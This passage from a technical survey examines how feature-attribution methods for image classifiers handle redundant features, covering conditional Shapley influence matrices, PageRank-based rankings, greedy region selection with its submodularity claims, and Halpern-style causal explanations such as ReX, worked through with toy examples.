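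Such a low threshold is less strict than it looks because the Shapley weights are also very small. With 196 features, the set that contains only $j$ has weight $1/(196 \times 195)$, or about $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$. If $i$ raises the score by 0.3 when $j$ is the only other feature present, and adds nothing to any larger set that contains $j$, its conditional influence is about $0.8 \times 10^{-5}$. Feature $i$ then counts as redundant given $j$, despite its substantial effect when only $j$ is present.

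Duplication also shrinks the entries. If the dog has $k$ interchangeable ear patches, the influence of one patch given the tail is $0.7/(k(k+1))$, which is 0.117 for two patches and 0.0125 for seven, while the tail's influence given an ear patch stays at 0.15. The number of near-copies in a picture therefore affects which pairs pass a fixed threshold.

In practice, the sampling method limits what the test can detect. Masoomi and colleagues drew 1,000 random orders for each feature, and $j$ came before $i$ in roughly 500 of them. For the pair to count as redundant, the contributions of $i$ in those orders must add up to no more than 0.01. Unless positive and negative contributions cancel, $i$ must therefore contribute almost nothing in any of them. The sample would usually miss a rare context, such as the one with only $j$ present.

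Masoomi and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity, since a higher threshold finds more true redundancies but also mislabels more features. When they raised the threshold and masked every feature that it marked as redundant, the model kept its original predictions up to a point, after which accuracy dropped sharply. They recommend choosing the threshold by looking for that point or by cross-validation, which means trying several thresholds on other examples. They acknowledge that someone explaining a single image may not have enough other examples to do so.

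### When redundancy carries over

If "bad" is interchangeable with "awful" and "awful" with "terrible", one would expect "bad" to be interchangeable with "terrible". If redundancy works this way, one can sort features into groups without checking each group as a whole. Masoomi and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect for the Shapley value. It has two premises:

- Once $j$ is present, adding $i$ changes the score by at most $\varepsilon$, whatever else is present.
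- Once $i$ is present, adding $k$ changes the score by at most $\delta$, whatever else is present.

The theorem then bounds the influence of $k$ given $j$. Let $S$ be any set that contains $j$ but not $k$. If $S$ contains $i$, the premise about $k$ limits the change from adding $k$ to $\delta$. If it does not, we can get from $S$ to $S \cup \{k\}$ by adding $i$, adding $k$, and then removing $i$. Adding and removing $i$ each change the score by at most $\varepsilon$ because $j$ is present, and adding $k$ changes it by at most $\delta$ because $i$ is present. So adding $k$ to any set that contains $j$ changes the score by at most $2\varepsilon + \delta$.

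The last step turns this into a bound on the weighted sum. The published result is

$$|E^2(k \mid j)| \le \frac{d!}{2}\,(2\varepsilon + \delta).$$

The factor $d!/2$ is much larger than it needs to be. In the proof, it is the number of orders in which $j$ comes before $k$, but the Shapley weights already include a division by $d!$. The weights of the sets that contain $j$ add up to the probability that $j$ comes before $k$, which is 1/2. With three features, they are 1/6 and 1/3, while $d!/2$ is 3. The bound can therefore be

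$$|E^2(k \mid j)| \le \tfrac12\,(2\varepsilon + \delta) = \varepsilon + \tfrac{\delta}{2}.$$

The published inequality is still true because its bound is looser, but it is useful only when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are exactly zero. For 196 features, $d!/2$ is about $10^{365}$, while the conditional influence of a score between 0 and 1 can never exceed 1/2. With the smaller factor, changes of at most 0.01 in both premises limit the influence of $k$ given $j$ to 0.015. The smaller factor also supports Masoomi and colleagues' further claim that near-redundancy carries along a chain of up to $\gamma/\varepsilon$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the threshold. Each additional step adds at most $2\varepsilon$ to the largest possible change, so after $n$ steps the conditional influence is below $n\varepsilon$.

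Even so, the theorem does not fully justify grouping features by a threshold, because it assumes a limit on the largest change in any context, while the threshold limits only a weighted average. For example, the feature that adds 0.3 only when $j$ is alone passes the threshold of $10^{-5}$, yet its $\varepsilon$ is 0.3.

Masoomi and colleagues show as a corollary that exact redundancy is transitive if $u$ is monotone. In that case, a conditional influence of zero means that every individual change is zero, so $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the bound are all zero. The paper gives mutual information, which measures how much the kept features reveal about the label, as an example of a monotone utility.

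Their experiments replace that utility with the model's probability for its predicted class, and they mention that the resulting matrices can contain negative entries, which a monotone $u$ could never produce. Class scores can rise when parts of an image are covered or removed. In the *Grad-CAM* test, for example, covering some regions raised the score for "tiger cat". In *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025) found that a standard 50-layer classifier had the largest gradients after they dropped 60 to 80 per cent of the pixels at random. This is only indirect support, because they measured gradients and not class scores.

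The husky table shows how transitivity then fails. The snow is redundant given the fur, because its gain and loss cancel. The face is redundant given the snow, because it adds nothing to any set that contains the snow. But the face adds 0.6 to the fur alone, so its influence given the fur is $0.6/6 = 0.1$. A grouping algorithm that relied on transitivity would treat the face as redundant given the fur, even though the fur scores 0.3 alone and 0.9 with the face.

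### Symmetric interaction scores

Researchers had measured interactions between features long before this. The Shapley interaction index and the Shapley–Taylor index both start from how far the joint effect of two features departs from the sum of their separate effects:

$$u(S \cup \{i,j\}) - u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S \cup \{j\}) + u(S).$$

They average this quantity over sets $S$ with different weights. Swapping $i$ and $j$ doesn't change it, so each pair gets one number. The quantity is −0.7 for the two ears in every context, and 0 for an ear and the tail.

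A zero in an interaction index means that, on average, the two features do not affect each other, as with the ear and the tail. A zero in the matrix of conditional influence means nearly the opposite, that one feature adds nothing once the other is present, as with the two ears.

The symmetric index also does not indicate which feature is redundant given the other. For the face and ear that score 0.9 and 0.4, it is $0.9 - 0.9 - 0.4 + 0 = -0.4$. Two interchangeable patches worth 0.4 each would also give −0.4, although each is redundant given the other. With only two features, the separate scores reveal the direction, because an overlap of 0.4 equals the ear's whole score but is less than half of the face's. With many features, the overlap and the separate scores are all averages over different contexts, so comparing them no longer settles which feature is redundant.

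### Redundancy in correlated data

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, use "redundancy" for a property of a model together with its data. They remove features by conditional expectation and split the model's output into a constant, a term for each feature and a term for each group of features. A group's term is what its members jointly add beyond the terms of all its smaller subsets.

The boat classifier looks only at the left-hand patch p, but the right-hand patch q always matches it. In a photograph with water, the expected output rises from the constant of 0.5 to 0.8 whether one knows p, q or both, so each patch's term is 0.3 and the pair's term must be −0.3. In photographs without water, all three terms have the opposite sign. The pair's term is therefore low whenever the output is high, and its covariance with the output is −0.09. Enouen and Liu classify an interaction as redundant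 when this covariance is negative and as synergistic when it is positive.

For comparison, suppose the two patches are independent, each showing water half the time, and the model outputs 0.8 when they match and 0.2 when they differ. Knowing only one patch leaves the expected output at 0.5. In a photograph with water in both, the pair's term is 0.3, and the covariance over all photographs is +0.09.

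The Shapley value divides each group's term equally among its members. In the boat data, p gets $0.3 - 0.15 = 0.15$, and in the matching model it gets $0 + 0.15 = 0.15$. The scores are identical although one case is pure redundancy and the other pure synergy. Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP cannot in general distinguish the two. Faith-SHAP, which extends SHAP to groups of features, has the same limitation for interactions larger than the group size it covers. Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model, whose output is a sum of separate functions of single features, and trusting SHAP only if that model matches the original's accuracy. On a bird-classification task, they found a large gap in accuracy between the two models.

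Conditional influence distinguishes these two cases when computed with conditional expectation. The influence of p given q is 0 in the boat data and 0.15 in the matching model. With a grey baseline, p has an influence of 0.3 given q in the boat classifier, while q has none given p because the classifier ignores q. Whether two patches are redundant therefore depends on how one removes them. Masoomi and colleagues describe the film review in terms of conditional expectation, but in their image experiments they set removed pixels to zero. Their image results therefore show how the model responds to blacked-out patches, and correlations in the data affect these results only to the extent that the model has learned them.

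### Redundancy given everything else

For Zheng and Raskutti, a feature is redundant if it adds nothing once all the other features are present, meaning that its leave-one-out score under $u$ is zero. If $u$ is monotone, a feature that is redundant given one other feature is also redundant in this sense, because the set of all other features contains that one. The reverse does not hold. In the example of the dog with the face, body and tail, the face is redundant given all the other patches but not given any single one of them.

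That makes their definition better at finding jointly redundant features, but it doesn't identify which features replace them. In the three-patch example, it marks both ears as redundant without linking them to each other, so selecting features this way keeps only the tail.

Their rule of taking the smallest contribution over all contexts matches their definition only under a condition they call null monotonicity, which holds if a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set containing it. A model whose score depends on two patches appearing together breaks this condition. If the score is 1 only when both the body and the tail are visible, the body adds 0 to an empty image and 1 to an image with the tail. The same holds for the tail, so the smallest contribution of each is 0 and both count as redundant under the rule, although covering either one lowers the score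 from 1 to 0.

Zheng and Raskutti prove that the condition holds in statistical feature selection, where the value of a set is the performance of the best predictor that uses only those features. The proof assumes that the outcome does not cause any of the features and that no two causal effects cancel by coincidence. These assumptions describe how the data arose and don't cover a fixed classifier's score on one masked photograph. When they discuss removing internal parts of a neural network, Zheng and Raskutti acknowledge that strong redundancy or nonlinear interactions may violate the condition.

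In its original setting, the MinShap rule selected features more consistently than a standard method that compares prediction error with and without each feature. The selection was repeated 100 times in a simulation with 20 features and a mostly linear model. The chosen sets had an average overlap of 0.98 for MinShap and 0.71 for the standard method, where 1 means identical sets. Testing a feature in several contexts seems to make the selection more stable, at least on tabular data with few features.

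### What the matrix divides up

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, object that the matrix of conditional influence divides up the prediction, when an account of interactions should divide up each feature's attribution. In the three-patch example, applying the definition to a feature given itself gives 0.85 for each ear and 0.767 for the tail. With these values on the diagonal, each column adds up to 1.0, the score of the full image. No row or column adds up to an ear's Shapley value of 0.35 or to the tail's 0.3.

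They also show that part of a feature's individual effect ends up in the entries for pairs. In their example, the function $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, half of the separate effect of $x_1$ appears as influence given $x_2$, and this would remain true without the interaction term. The same happens with the tail in the dog photograph. It adds 0.3 whatever else is visible, but the matrix gives it 0.15 given each ear, which a reader could mistake for an interaction.

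The entry for an ear given the tail is distorted in another way. Doubling 0.117 gives 0.233, the ear's average contribution once the tail has entered, which is less than its overall average of 0.35. The average is lower even though the tail has no effect on the ears, because in orders where the tail comes before the left ear, the left ear tends to enter late, when the right ear is more likely to be there already.

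Baniecki and colleagues treat the attribution of feature $i$ as a game among the other features and compute how much each one changes it. For the left ear in the three-patch example, this gives 0.7 for the ear alone, −0.35 from the right ear and 0 from the tail, which add up to its Shapley value of 0.35. These values are easier to read than the matrix because a zero here means that the tail has no effect on the ear's score. The method also works with attributions based on gradients or attention weights, which conditional influence does not cover.

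When the attribution is the Shapley value, however, their measure is symmetric, as they acknowledge. For the face and ear that score 0.9 and 0.4, it gives −0.2 in both directions. The matrix of conditional influence gives 0 in one direction and 0.25 in the other, and that asymmetry identifies the ear as the dispensable one.

The objection holds for the non-zero entries, which mix a feature's own effect with its interactions and its likely position in the order. It is less of a problem for the definition of redundancy, which depends only on whether an entry is zero, and a zero has a clear meaning when $u$ is monotone. The objection applies more strongly to a ranking that uses the sizes of all the entries.

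## How redundancy is turned into a ranking of pixels or regions

The matrix of conditional influence has one number for every ordered pair of patches, but a heat map needs one number per patch. Masoomi and colleagues therefore treat the matrix as a graph and score each patch with PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages by the links between them. Sorting the patches by these scores gives the redundancy ranking.

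### Filling the matrix

For each feature $i$, the algorithm draws a random order of all the features and runs the model twice, once on the features that come before $i$ and once with $i$ added. The difference between the two outputs is the marginal contribution of $i$. An ordinary Shapley estimate adds it to a single running total for $i$. Masoomi and colleagues instead keep a separate total for each other feature $j$ and add the difference to that total whenever $j$ comes before $i$. After 1,000 orders, they divide every total by 1,000.

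In the three-patch example, one possible order is tail, left ear, right ear. The left ear adds 0.7 to an image that shows only the tail, so the algorithm records 0.7 in the entry for the left ear given the tail. The right ear then adds nothing, so the algorithm records zero in two entries, the right ear given the tail and the right ear given the left ear.

The bookkeeping needs no extra model runs, but any particular $j$ comes before $i$ in only half of the orders, so Masoomi and colleagues note that the matrix needs twice as many samples as ordinary Shapley values for the same accuracy. With 196 features and 1,000 orders per feature, explaining one digit takes 392,000 model runs.

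A second version builds on KernelSHAP's regression over randomly masked images and is much faster but somewhat less accurate. To get the matrix column for feature $j$, the algorithm sets the score to zero for every masked image that lacks $j$ and refits the regression. The masked images stay the same, so the model doesn't have to run again. Most of the regression depends only on which features were present in which sample, so the algorithm computes that part once and gets each column from two matrix multiplications.

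### Walking on the graph

In the graph, each feature is a node, and the arrow from $j$ to $i$ is weighted by the conditional influence of $i$ given $j$. PageRank is based on a walker who moves from node to node, choosing among the outgoing arrows in proportion to their weights and occasionally jumping to a random node. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there. From the left ear, for example, the walker is more likely to move to patches that still matter when the left ear is visible. A patch therefore gets a high score if it keeps its influence beside every other patch, and a lower score if it loses influence beside some of them.

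The weights have to be positive, because PageRank turns them into probabilities. Some entries of the matrix can be negative, so Masoomi and colleagues first pass every entry through the softplus function:

$$\mathrm{softplus}(x) = \ln(1 + e^x).$$

Softplus turns an influence of −0.2 into 0.598, 0 into 0.693 and 0.2 into 0.798. The order of the entries stays the same, so patches that lower the score still rank below patches that do nothing. But an influence of zero now has a positive weight, so the walker can go from one ear to the other even though the second ear adds nothing. Masoomi and colleagues also add $10^{-70}$ to every entry so that no part of the graph is cut off, which is unnecessary because softplus already gives every arrow a positive weight.

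With $w_{ji}$ for the weight of the arrow from $j$ to $i$ after softplus, the scores $s_i$ solve

$$s_i = \frac{1-\alpha}{d} + \alpha \sum_{j} \frac{w_{ji}}{\sum_k w_{jk}}\; s_j ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the damping factor, set to 0.85. Masoomi and colleagues describe $\alpha$ in their appendix as the probability of a random jump, which would have the walker jump at 85 per cent of steps. They ran their experiments with the scikit-network library, though, and de Lara and Bonald (2019), in *Source code for sknetwork.ranking.pagerank*, define the factor as the probability of continuing the walk. The walker therefore follows an arrow 85 per cent of the time and jumps 15 per cent of the time.

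Here are the results for the three patches, leaving out arrows from a patch to itself:

| Patch | Shapley value | PageRank, raw weights | PageRank after softplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (left ear) | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.328 |
| b (right ear) | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.328 |
| c (tail) | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.344 |

On the raw weights, a walker who follows an arrow from either ear always goes to the tail, because the other ear adds nothing. From the tail, the walker goes to either ear with equal probability. After softplus, the walker moves from an ear to the tail 53 per cent of the time and to the other ear 47 per cent of the time, which brings the scores much closer together. Both versions rank the tail first, while the Shapley value ranks the ears first.

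The published pseudocode includes the arrows from a patch to itself. The sampling version keeps zeros on the diagonal of the matrix, which softplus turns into weights of 0.693, so the tail gets 0.342 and each ear 0.329. The KernelSHAP version fills the diagonal with each feature's influence given itself, so the tail gets 0.337 and each ear 0.332. The tail ranks above the ears in every case, but the gap is small.

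### What the ranking measures

Masoomi and colleagues do not identify a simpler quantity that the final scores follow, but one can derive it from their definitions. Add up the influence that feature $i$ keeps beside each of the other features:

$$R_i = \sum_{j \neq i} E^2(i \mid j).$$

A set $S$ enters this sum once for every feature $j$ that it contains, which is $|S|$ times. So

$$R_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} |S| \cdot \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\bigr).$$

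This is the Shapley formula with each set weighted by its size. The sampling procedure applies the same weighting because it records a feature's contribution in one entry for each earlier feature. A contribution made after 100 other features therefore counts 100 times, and a contribution to an empty image does not count. In the three-patch example, $R$ is 0.117 for each ear and 0.3 for the tail. Two thirds of an ear's Shapley value comes from the orders in which that ear enters first, which have zero weight in $R$.

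Larger sets get more weight, so the ranking is closer to leave-one-out, which considers only the largest set. The effect is strong with three patches, where the largest set gets two thirds of the weight, but much weaker for real images. With 196 features, the largest set gets about 1 per cent of the weight, compared with 0.5 per cent under the Shapley value. Sets that contain at least half of the features together get about 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under the Shapley value.

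One can also see the lean in how fast copies lose credit. Suppose the photograph of the dog also has many blank patches, as most images do, and rescale $R$ so that a patch that always adds 0.3 scores 0.3. If $k$ interchangeable ear patches are together worth 0.7, each of them gets about $1.4/(k(k+1))$:

| Interchangeable patches | Shapley value, each copy | Size-weighted sum, each copy | Leave-one-out, each copy |
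|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.233 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.233 | 0.117 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0 |

The tail, at 0.3, ranks above the ears once there are two ears, whereas Shapley values rank it first only when there are three or more. So the redundancy ranking strengthens the dilution of repeated features that Shapley values already cause. The ranking's stated purpose is to push repeated features down, so whether this is a fault depends on what the ranking is used for.

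The remaining step is from $R$ to the PageRank scores. For small $x$,

$$\mathrm{softplus}(x) \approx \ln 2 + \frac{x}{2} + \frac{x^2}{8},$$

so softplus is close to a straight line near zero. The constant $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ is much larger than most entries of the matrix. The walker is therefore almost equally likely to go anywhere, and every score is close to $1/d$. If the diagonal entries are zero before softplus, as in the sampling version, the scores are approximately

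$$s_i \approx \frac1d + \frac{\alpha}{2 \ln 2 \; d^2}\,\bigl(R_i - \bar R\bigr),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of all the $R_i$. For the three patches this gives 0.342 and 0.329, which match the exact scores to three decimals. The damping factor only stretches or shrinks the differences, so changing it should hardly affect the order. For 196 features all the scores lie close to 0.005, and a heat map needs rescaling before anyone could see a difference.

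The approximation is accurate only when the entries are small, and Masoomi and colleagues keep them small by using the model's probability as the utility. If adding a feature never lowers the probability, the entries in each column add up to at most 1, so with 196 features a typical entry is around 0.005 or less and the squared term is negligible. Entries could be much larger if the utility were the raw score that a network converts into a probability. Softplus would then be close to $x$, and PageRank would behave more as it does on the raw weights. The terms that the approximation leaves out can also make features with nearly equal $R$ swap places in the ranking.

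Leaving out the arrows from a feature to itself also adds a correction, equal to the total influence that the other features keep given $i$, divided by $d-1$. The correction is small for 196 features but can decide the order when there are only a few. For example, suppose a face scores 0.9 alone, an ear scores 0.4 alone, and the two score 0.9 together. The ear is redundant given the face, so the face should come first. But with only two nodes and no arrows back to themselves, the walker alternates between them, and both get 0.5. When softplus turns the diagonal zeros into weights of 0.693, the face gets 0.518 and the ear 0.482.

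### Breaking ties with Shapley values

Masoomi and colleagues found that some features had identical PageRank scores, which would leave their order to chance. They therefore tried personalised PageRank, in which the walker's random jumps land more often on some nodes than on others. They based the landing probabilities on the Shapley values, so that features with similar redundancy would be ordered by their individual influence. They reported that this slightly improved the results when they masked a large share of the features.

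In the three-patch example, the personalised scores are 0.340 for the tail and 0.330 for each ear. The ears are still tied because their Shapley values are also equal. Personalisation can separate two equally redundant features that differ in influence, but not exact copies.

For images with hundreds of features, personalisation probably does far more than break ties. If the landing probabilities are proportional to the Shapley values, the jumps add $0.15\,\phi_i/\sum_j \phi_j$ to the score of feature $i$. The sum is at most 1 when the model's output is a probability, so the jumps add at least $0.15\,\phi_i$. The arrows distinguish between features much less. When adding a feature never lowers the model's output, the part of $s_i$ that depends on the conditional influence of $i$ is at most about $0.61\,\phi_i/d$, or $0.003\,\phi_i$ with 196 features. Masoomi and colleagues describe personalisation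 as interpolating between the two rankings, and with this many features the result is close to an ordinary Shapley ranking. If one adds 193 blank patches to the dog photograph, for example, the ears move back above the tail.

Shapley values can be negative but probabilities can't, so Masoomi and colleagues suggest using the absolute values. In their film review, the jumps would then often land on "surprisingly" and raise its rank, even though it was redundant given "worst".

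### The redundancy graph

Masoomi and colleagues build a second graph, which records only whether one feature is redundant given another. It has an unweighted arrow from $j$ to $i$ whenever the absolute value of the conditional influence of $i$ given $j$ is at most $10^{-5}$. A standard search algorithm then finds the groups of interchangeable features, in which every feature can be reached from every other by following arrows. In the three-patch example, the two ears form one group and the tail is in a group by itself.

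They then merge each group into a single node. The resulting graph has no loops, so it has sources, which have no incoming arrows, and sinks, which have no outgoing ones. No other node makes a source redundant. In the example of the face and the ear, an arrow runs from the face to the ear, so the face is the source and the ear is the redundant sink. In the weighted graph, arrows instead lead towards features that keep their influence, so the sinks are the important nodes.

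They find the two ends by running PageRank on each connected part of the merged graph. In the text of their paper, the highest-scoring node is the sink and the lowest-scoring node is the source, but in the pseudocode it is the other way round.

The text is right for the graph as the paper defines it, because the walker follows the arrows and ends up at the sinks. If the walker jumps to a random node whenever there is no arrow to follow, the ear gets about 0.65 and the face about 0.35. The pseudocode would label the ear as the source, so someone who masked the supposedly redundant sink would cover the face. The pseudocode would be correct if the matrix were passed to PageRank untransposed. The sampling algorithm stores the influence of $i$ given $j$ in row $i$ and column $j$, so a program that reads rows as starting points would reverse every arrow. The paper does not make clear which way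 the experiments read the matrix.

The pseudocode also leaves some nodes unclassified, because it picks only one source and one sink from each connected part. In the three-patch example, no arrow connects the ears to the tail, so each group is both the source and the sink of its own part. Yet the shares of features that Masoomi and colleagues report as sources and as sinks add up to 100 per cent on every dataset, so their implementation must have a further rule that assigns each feature to exactly one side.

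### Identical features get identical scores

Suppose a photograph shows an animal's two ears and two front paws. Either ear adds 0.6 to the utility and either paw adds 0.4, but the second of each pair adds nothing, so all four patches together have a utility of 1.0. The two ears are interchangeable in the utility function and therefore in the matrix, so PageRank must give them the same score. The paws also tie, at a lower score. The ranking is ear, ear, paw, paw, and the top two patches together have a utility of only 0.6, while one ear and one paw would have 1.0.

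The Shapley value, leave-one-out and any other symmetric score give the same score to two interchangeable copies of a feature. They can move the pair up or down the ranking, but they can't put one copy near the top and the other near the bottom, as a compact explanation requires. Someone who wants to know which patches can affect the output may prefer the tie, because the model responds to both copies in the same way.

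One can get a compact explanation from the redundancy graph by keeping one member of each interchangeable group and masking the others, which in this example leaves one ear and one paw. Masoomi and colleagues used this as the most extreme version of their masking test. The resulting set of features has no order, and the method works only if the members of each group are truly interchangeable, which the threshold doesn't guarantee. Large areas of irrelevant sky also form a group, so the method would keep a patch of sky.

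### Choosing regions one at a time

Greedy selection gives an order without this limit, because it scores the remaining regions again after every choice. It starts with an empty image and repeatedly adds the region that most raises the score given those already chosen. In the photograph with ears and paws, it picks an ear, which raises the score by 0.6, and then a paw, which raises it by 0.4. The other ear and paw add nothing more, so they come last. Ranking $N$ regions takes $N(N+1)/2$ evaluations, which is 19,306 for 196 regions and far fewer than the 392,000 needed to sample the matrix.

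*Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) selects image regions greedily, using an objective with four terms. Consistency measures how closely the network's internal features for the selected regions resemble those of the whole image. Collaboration measures how much that resemblance drops when the selected regions are removed from the image. Confidence is higher when the model's prediction for the selection is more certain. Effectiveness discourages redundancy by adding up the distances between each selected region's internal features and those of the most similar other selected region. Choosing two regions with similar features therefore adds little to the objective.

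On photographs of faces, removing the effectiveness term lowered the area under the insertion curve, where higher is better, from 0.58 to 0.26 and raised the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, from 0.11 to 0.20. On photographs of birds, the areas barely changed, from 0.726 to 0.723 for insertion and from 0.061 to 0.062 for deletion. Faces have paired features such as eyes, which may explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't test this.

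Their way of dividing the image can also hide redundancy before the search begins. They start from an existing heat map and group patches with neighbouring ranks into the same region. Two ears with equal scores would have neighbouring ranks, so they would often end up in one region. Covering that region removes both ears, so the search can't detect that they are redundant with each other.

### Whether greedy selection comes with a guarantee

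In 2024, Chen and colleagues justified their search with a theorem about submodular functions. A function of sets is submodular if adding a region to a set never gains more than adding it to a subset of that set. The score in the three-patch example has this property, because the right ear adds 0.7 to an empty image and nothing once the left ear is there. If a function is submodular and adding a region never lowers its value, the first $k$ greedy choices achieve at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best value possible with any $k$ regions. They offered a proof that their objective meets both conditions, assuming that each added region contributes to the interpretation.

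Neural networks easily break the first condition. A classifier that needs both the body and the tail breaks it, and greedy selection then has no reason to start with either. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) no longer claim the guarantee in their follow-up paper, whose main title is also *Less is More*. They allow for regions that reinforce or interfere with one another, and they justify their method, LiMA, by its performance. LiMA builds the ranking from both ends, putting weak regions at the bottom while it looks for strong ones. With 49 regions, it evaluates 805 candidates, compared with 1,225 for the ordinary search.

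Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, go further and prove that the main part of such objectives cannot be submodular except in a trivial case. With $u$ as the score, this part is

$$F(X) = u(X) + u(D) - u(D \setminus X).$$

$F$ is high for regions that are enough to restore the prediction and whose removal destroys it. The theorem fails because adding a region raises $F$ by the same amount whether it is added first or last, when every other region is already selected. For region $i$, that amount is $u(\{i\}) - u(\varnothing) + u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$. If gains can never grow as the selection gets larger, all the gains in between must be equal too. $F$ is then just a sum of separate scores, one for each region, with no interactions between regions.

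Not every paper takes this result into account. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) still claims the guarantee for its greedy method. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) acknowledges that interactions between regions may break the condition, but says that greedy search remains effective and gives lower ranks to regions that mostly repeat evidence already selected.

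The three-patch example shows that greedy search does not always do this when the objective is $F$. The left ear alone gives $F = 0.7 + 1.0 - 1.0 = 0.7$, and the tail alone gives 0.6. After the left ear, adding the tail raises $F$ by 0.6, but adding the right ear raises it by 0.7, because removing both ears lowers the model's output by 0.7. The greedy order is therefore left ear, right ear, tail, the same as the Shapley ranking. The tail comes last because there are exactly two interchangeable ears. With three or more, the second ear adds nothing to $F$ while others remain in the image, and the tail moves up to second place.

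The weights of the terms also matter, so two methods that both use greedy search can rank the same features differently. LiMA multiplies consistency by 20 and collaboration by 5. If both terms use the toy model's score, then after the left ear the tail gains $20 \times 0.3 + 5 \times 0.3 = 7.5$ and the right ear gains $5 \times 0.7 = 3.5$, so the tail comes second. LiMA's effectiveness term has a weight of 0.01 and would hardly affect this choice. Gu and colleagues weight the two main terms equally in their experiments, which ranks both ears ahead of the tail.

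Gu and colleagues compared greedy search with other methods on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, each cut into 50 superpixels. With CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, greedy search had an insertion area of 0.82 and a deletion area of 0.14. The best of the other existing methods, HSIC, which measures the statistical dependence between random masks and the output, had 0.68 and 0.26. The advantage is large partly because the search selects regions by how the score changes when they are shown or removed, and the insertion and deletion curves measure those same changes.

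Their own method, PhaseWin, drops weak candidates and, after each choice, rescores only a small window of promising ones instead of every remaining region. This cut the average number of model runs from 1,736 to 872 and gave 0.80 and 0.16. Their theory assumes that an image consists of blocks, where the first region chosen from a block brings a large gain and later ones bring little. This describes the ears well if one looks only at $u$. Under $F$, the second ear brings as much as the first, so each ear would have to be its own block.

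Greedy search also treats identical regions differently. LiMA turns the search order into a heat map by giving the first region a base value and setting each later region's score below the previous one's by the size of the change it causes in consistency plus collaboration. With a base value of 1 and the order left ear, tail, right ear, the scores are 1, 0.4 and −0.3. The two ears get the highest and lowest scores, although the model responds to them in the same way and only an arbitrary tie-break put the left one first.

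## What it means for a model to use a feature it could do without

For the same toy model, LiMA's heat map gives one ear the highest score and the other the lowest, leave-one-out gives both ears zero, and the Shapley value gives each ear 0.35. The scores differ partly because "the model uses this patch" can mean several things, and those meanings lead to different answers when the model could do without the patch.

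### Three readings of "use"

A model can use a patch in three senses. The first is necessity, which means that the output would change without the patch. Leave-one-out measures this. The second is membership in a minimal sufficient subset, a set of patches that is enough by itself and has no smaller part that is also enough. If the subset did not have to be minimal, the whole photograph would qualify, and every patch of blank sky would count as used. The third is contribution, which means that the patch plays a part in the computation on this image, regardless of what would happen if someone covered it.

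The answers also depend on whether the output is the score or the label. Suppose, as before, that the toy model labels a photograph "dog" whenever $u$ is above 0.5, so one ear is enough and the tail never changes the label. The minimal sufficient subsets are {a} and {b} for the label, and {a, c} and {b, c} for the full score of 1.0.

| Reading | a (left ear) | b (right ear) | c (tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
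| Necessary for the label | no | no | no |
| Necessary for the full score | no | no | yes |
| In a minimal set sufficient for the label | yes | yes | no |
| In a minimal set sufficient for the full score | yes | yes | yes |
| Contributes to the score | depends on the model's internals | depends on the model's internals | yes |

Removal tests cannot fill in the last row for the ears. One version of the toy model might add the signals from the two ears and cap the sum. Another might check the left ear first and turn to the right ear only if the left one is missing. Both versions give the same score for all eight sets of patches, so every method based on $u$ gives the same result for both. On the full photograph, though, the first version adds the right ear's signal to the sum, while the second never checks the right ear. Real networks have components that behave a little like the second version,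 such as max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in a small region. Finding out which ear's signal got through requires looking inside the network.

A faithful explanation of the label should therefore show that either ear is sufficient. A map with two dark ears wrongly suggests that the ears don't matter, and a map with two bright ears can wrongly suggest that both are necessary.

### Causes that have a backup

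The same puzzle arises in the theory of causation. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, describe two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where either match alone would burn the forest down. Neither match passes the simplest test for a cause, because the forest would have burned without it. But it would be odd to conclude that nothing caused the fire.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern defined "actual cause" in a way that handles such cases. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if the facts and the outcome both occurred, changing the facts would have prevented the outcome (possibly while holding some other facts at their actual values), and no smaller part of the set passes the same test. For the fire, the actual cause is the two matches together. Halpern also counts each part of a cause as a cause, so each arsonist caused the fire.

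The ears are like the matches. The smallest change that removes the label "dog" is covering both ears, so each ear is part of an actual cause. The tail is not part of that change, because covering it adds nothing once both ears are covered.

In Halpern's account, sufficiency depends on the range of situations considered. If some of those situations require two matches to start the fire, one match is not sufficient across the range, but two are. Similarly, an image patch may be sufficient on a black background but not on a blurred one.

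### The causal model behind ReX

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) turns this theory into a tool called ReX. Its causal model has only two layers. The first has one variable per pixel, set to 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a masking value covers it. The second has a single variable $O$, which is 1 if the classifier gives the masked image the same label as the original and 0 otherwise. Because $O$ represents the whole network, the causal model can express necessity and sufficiency but not contribution.

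They define an explanation as a minimal sufficient subset, which is a set of pixels $S$ such that $O = 1$ when only $S$ is visible, and $O = 0$ for every smaller set contained in $S$. They prove that this matches Halpern's definition if one starts from the blank image and treats the covering of the pixels in $S$ as the cause of the original label's absence. The proof assumes that the blank image has a different label. If it already has the original one, the explanation is the empty set. This could happen in practice, since Picard and colleagues found that models confidently predict some class from most baselines.

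ReX ranks pixels by their degree of responsibility. If $S_i$ is the smallest explanation that contains pixel $i$, then

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|},$$

and $r_i = 0$ if no explanation contains it. A replaceable cause keeps a positive score, because the definition never asks what happens when something else takes its place.

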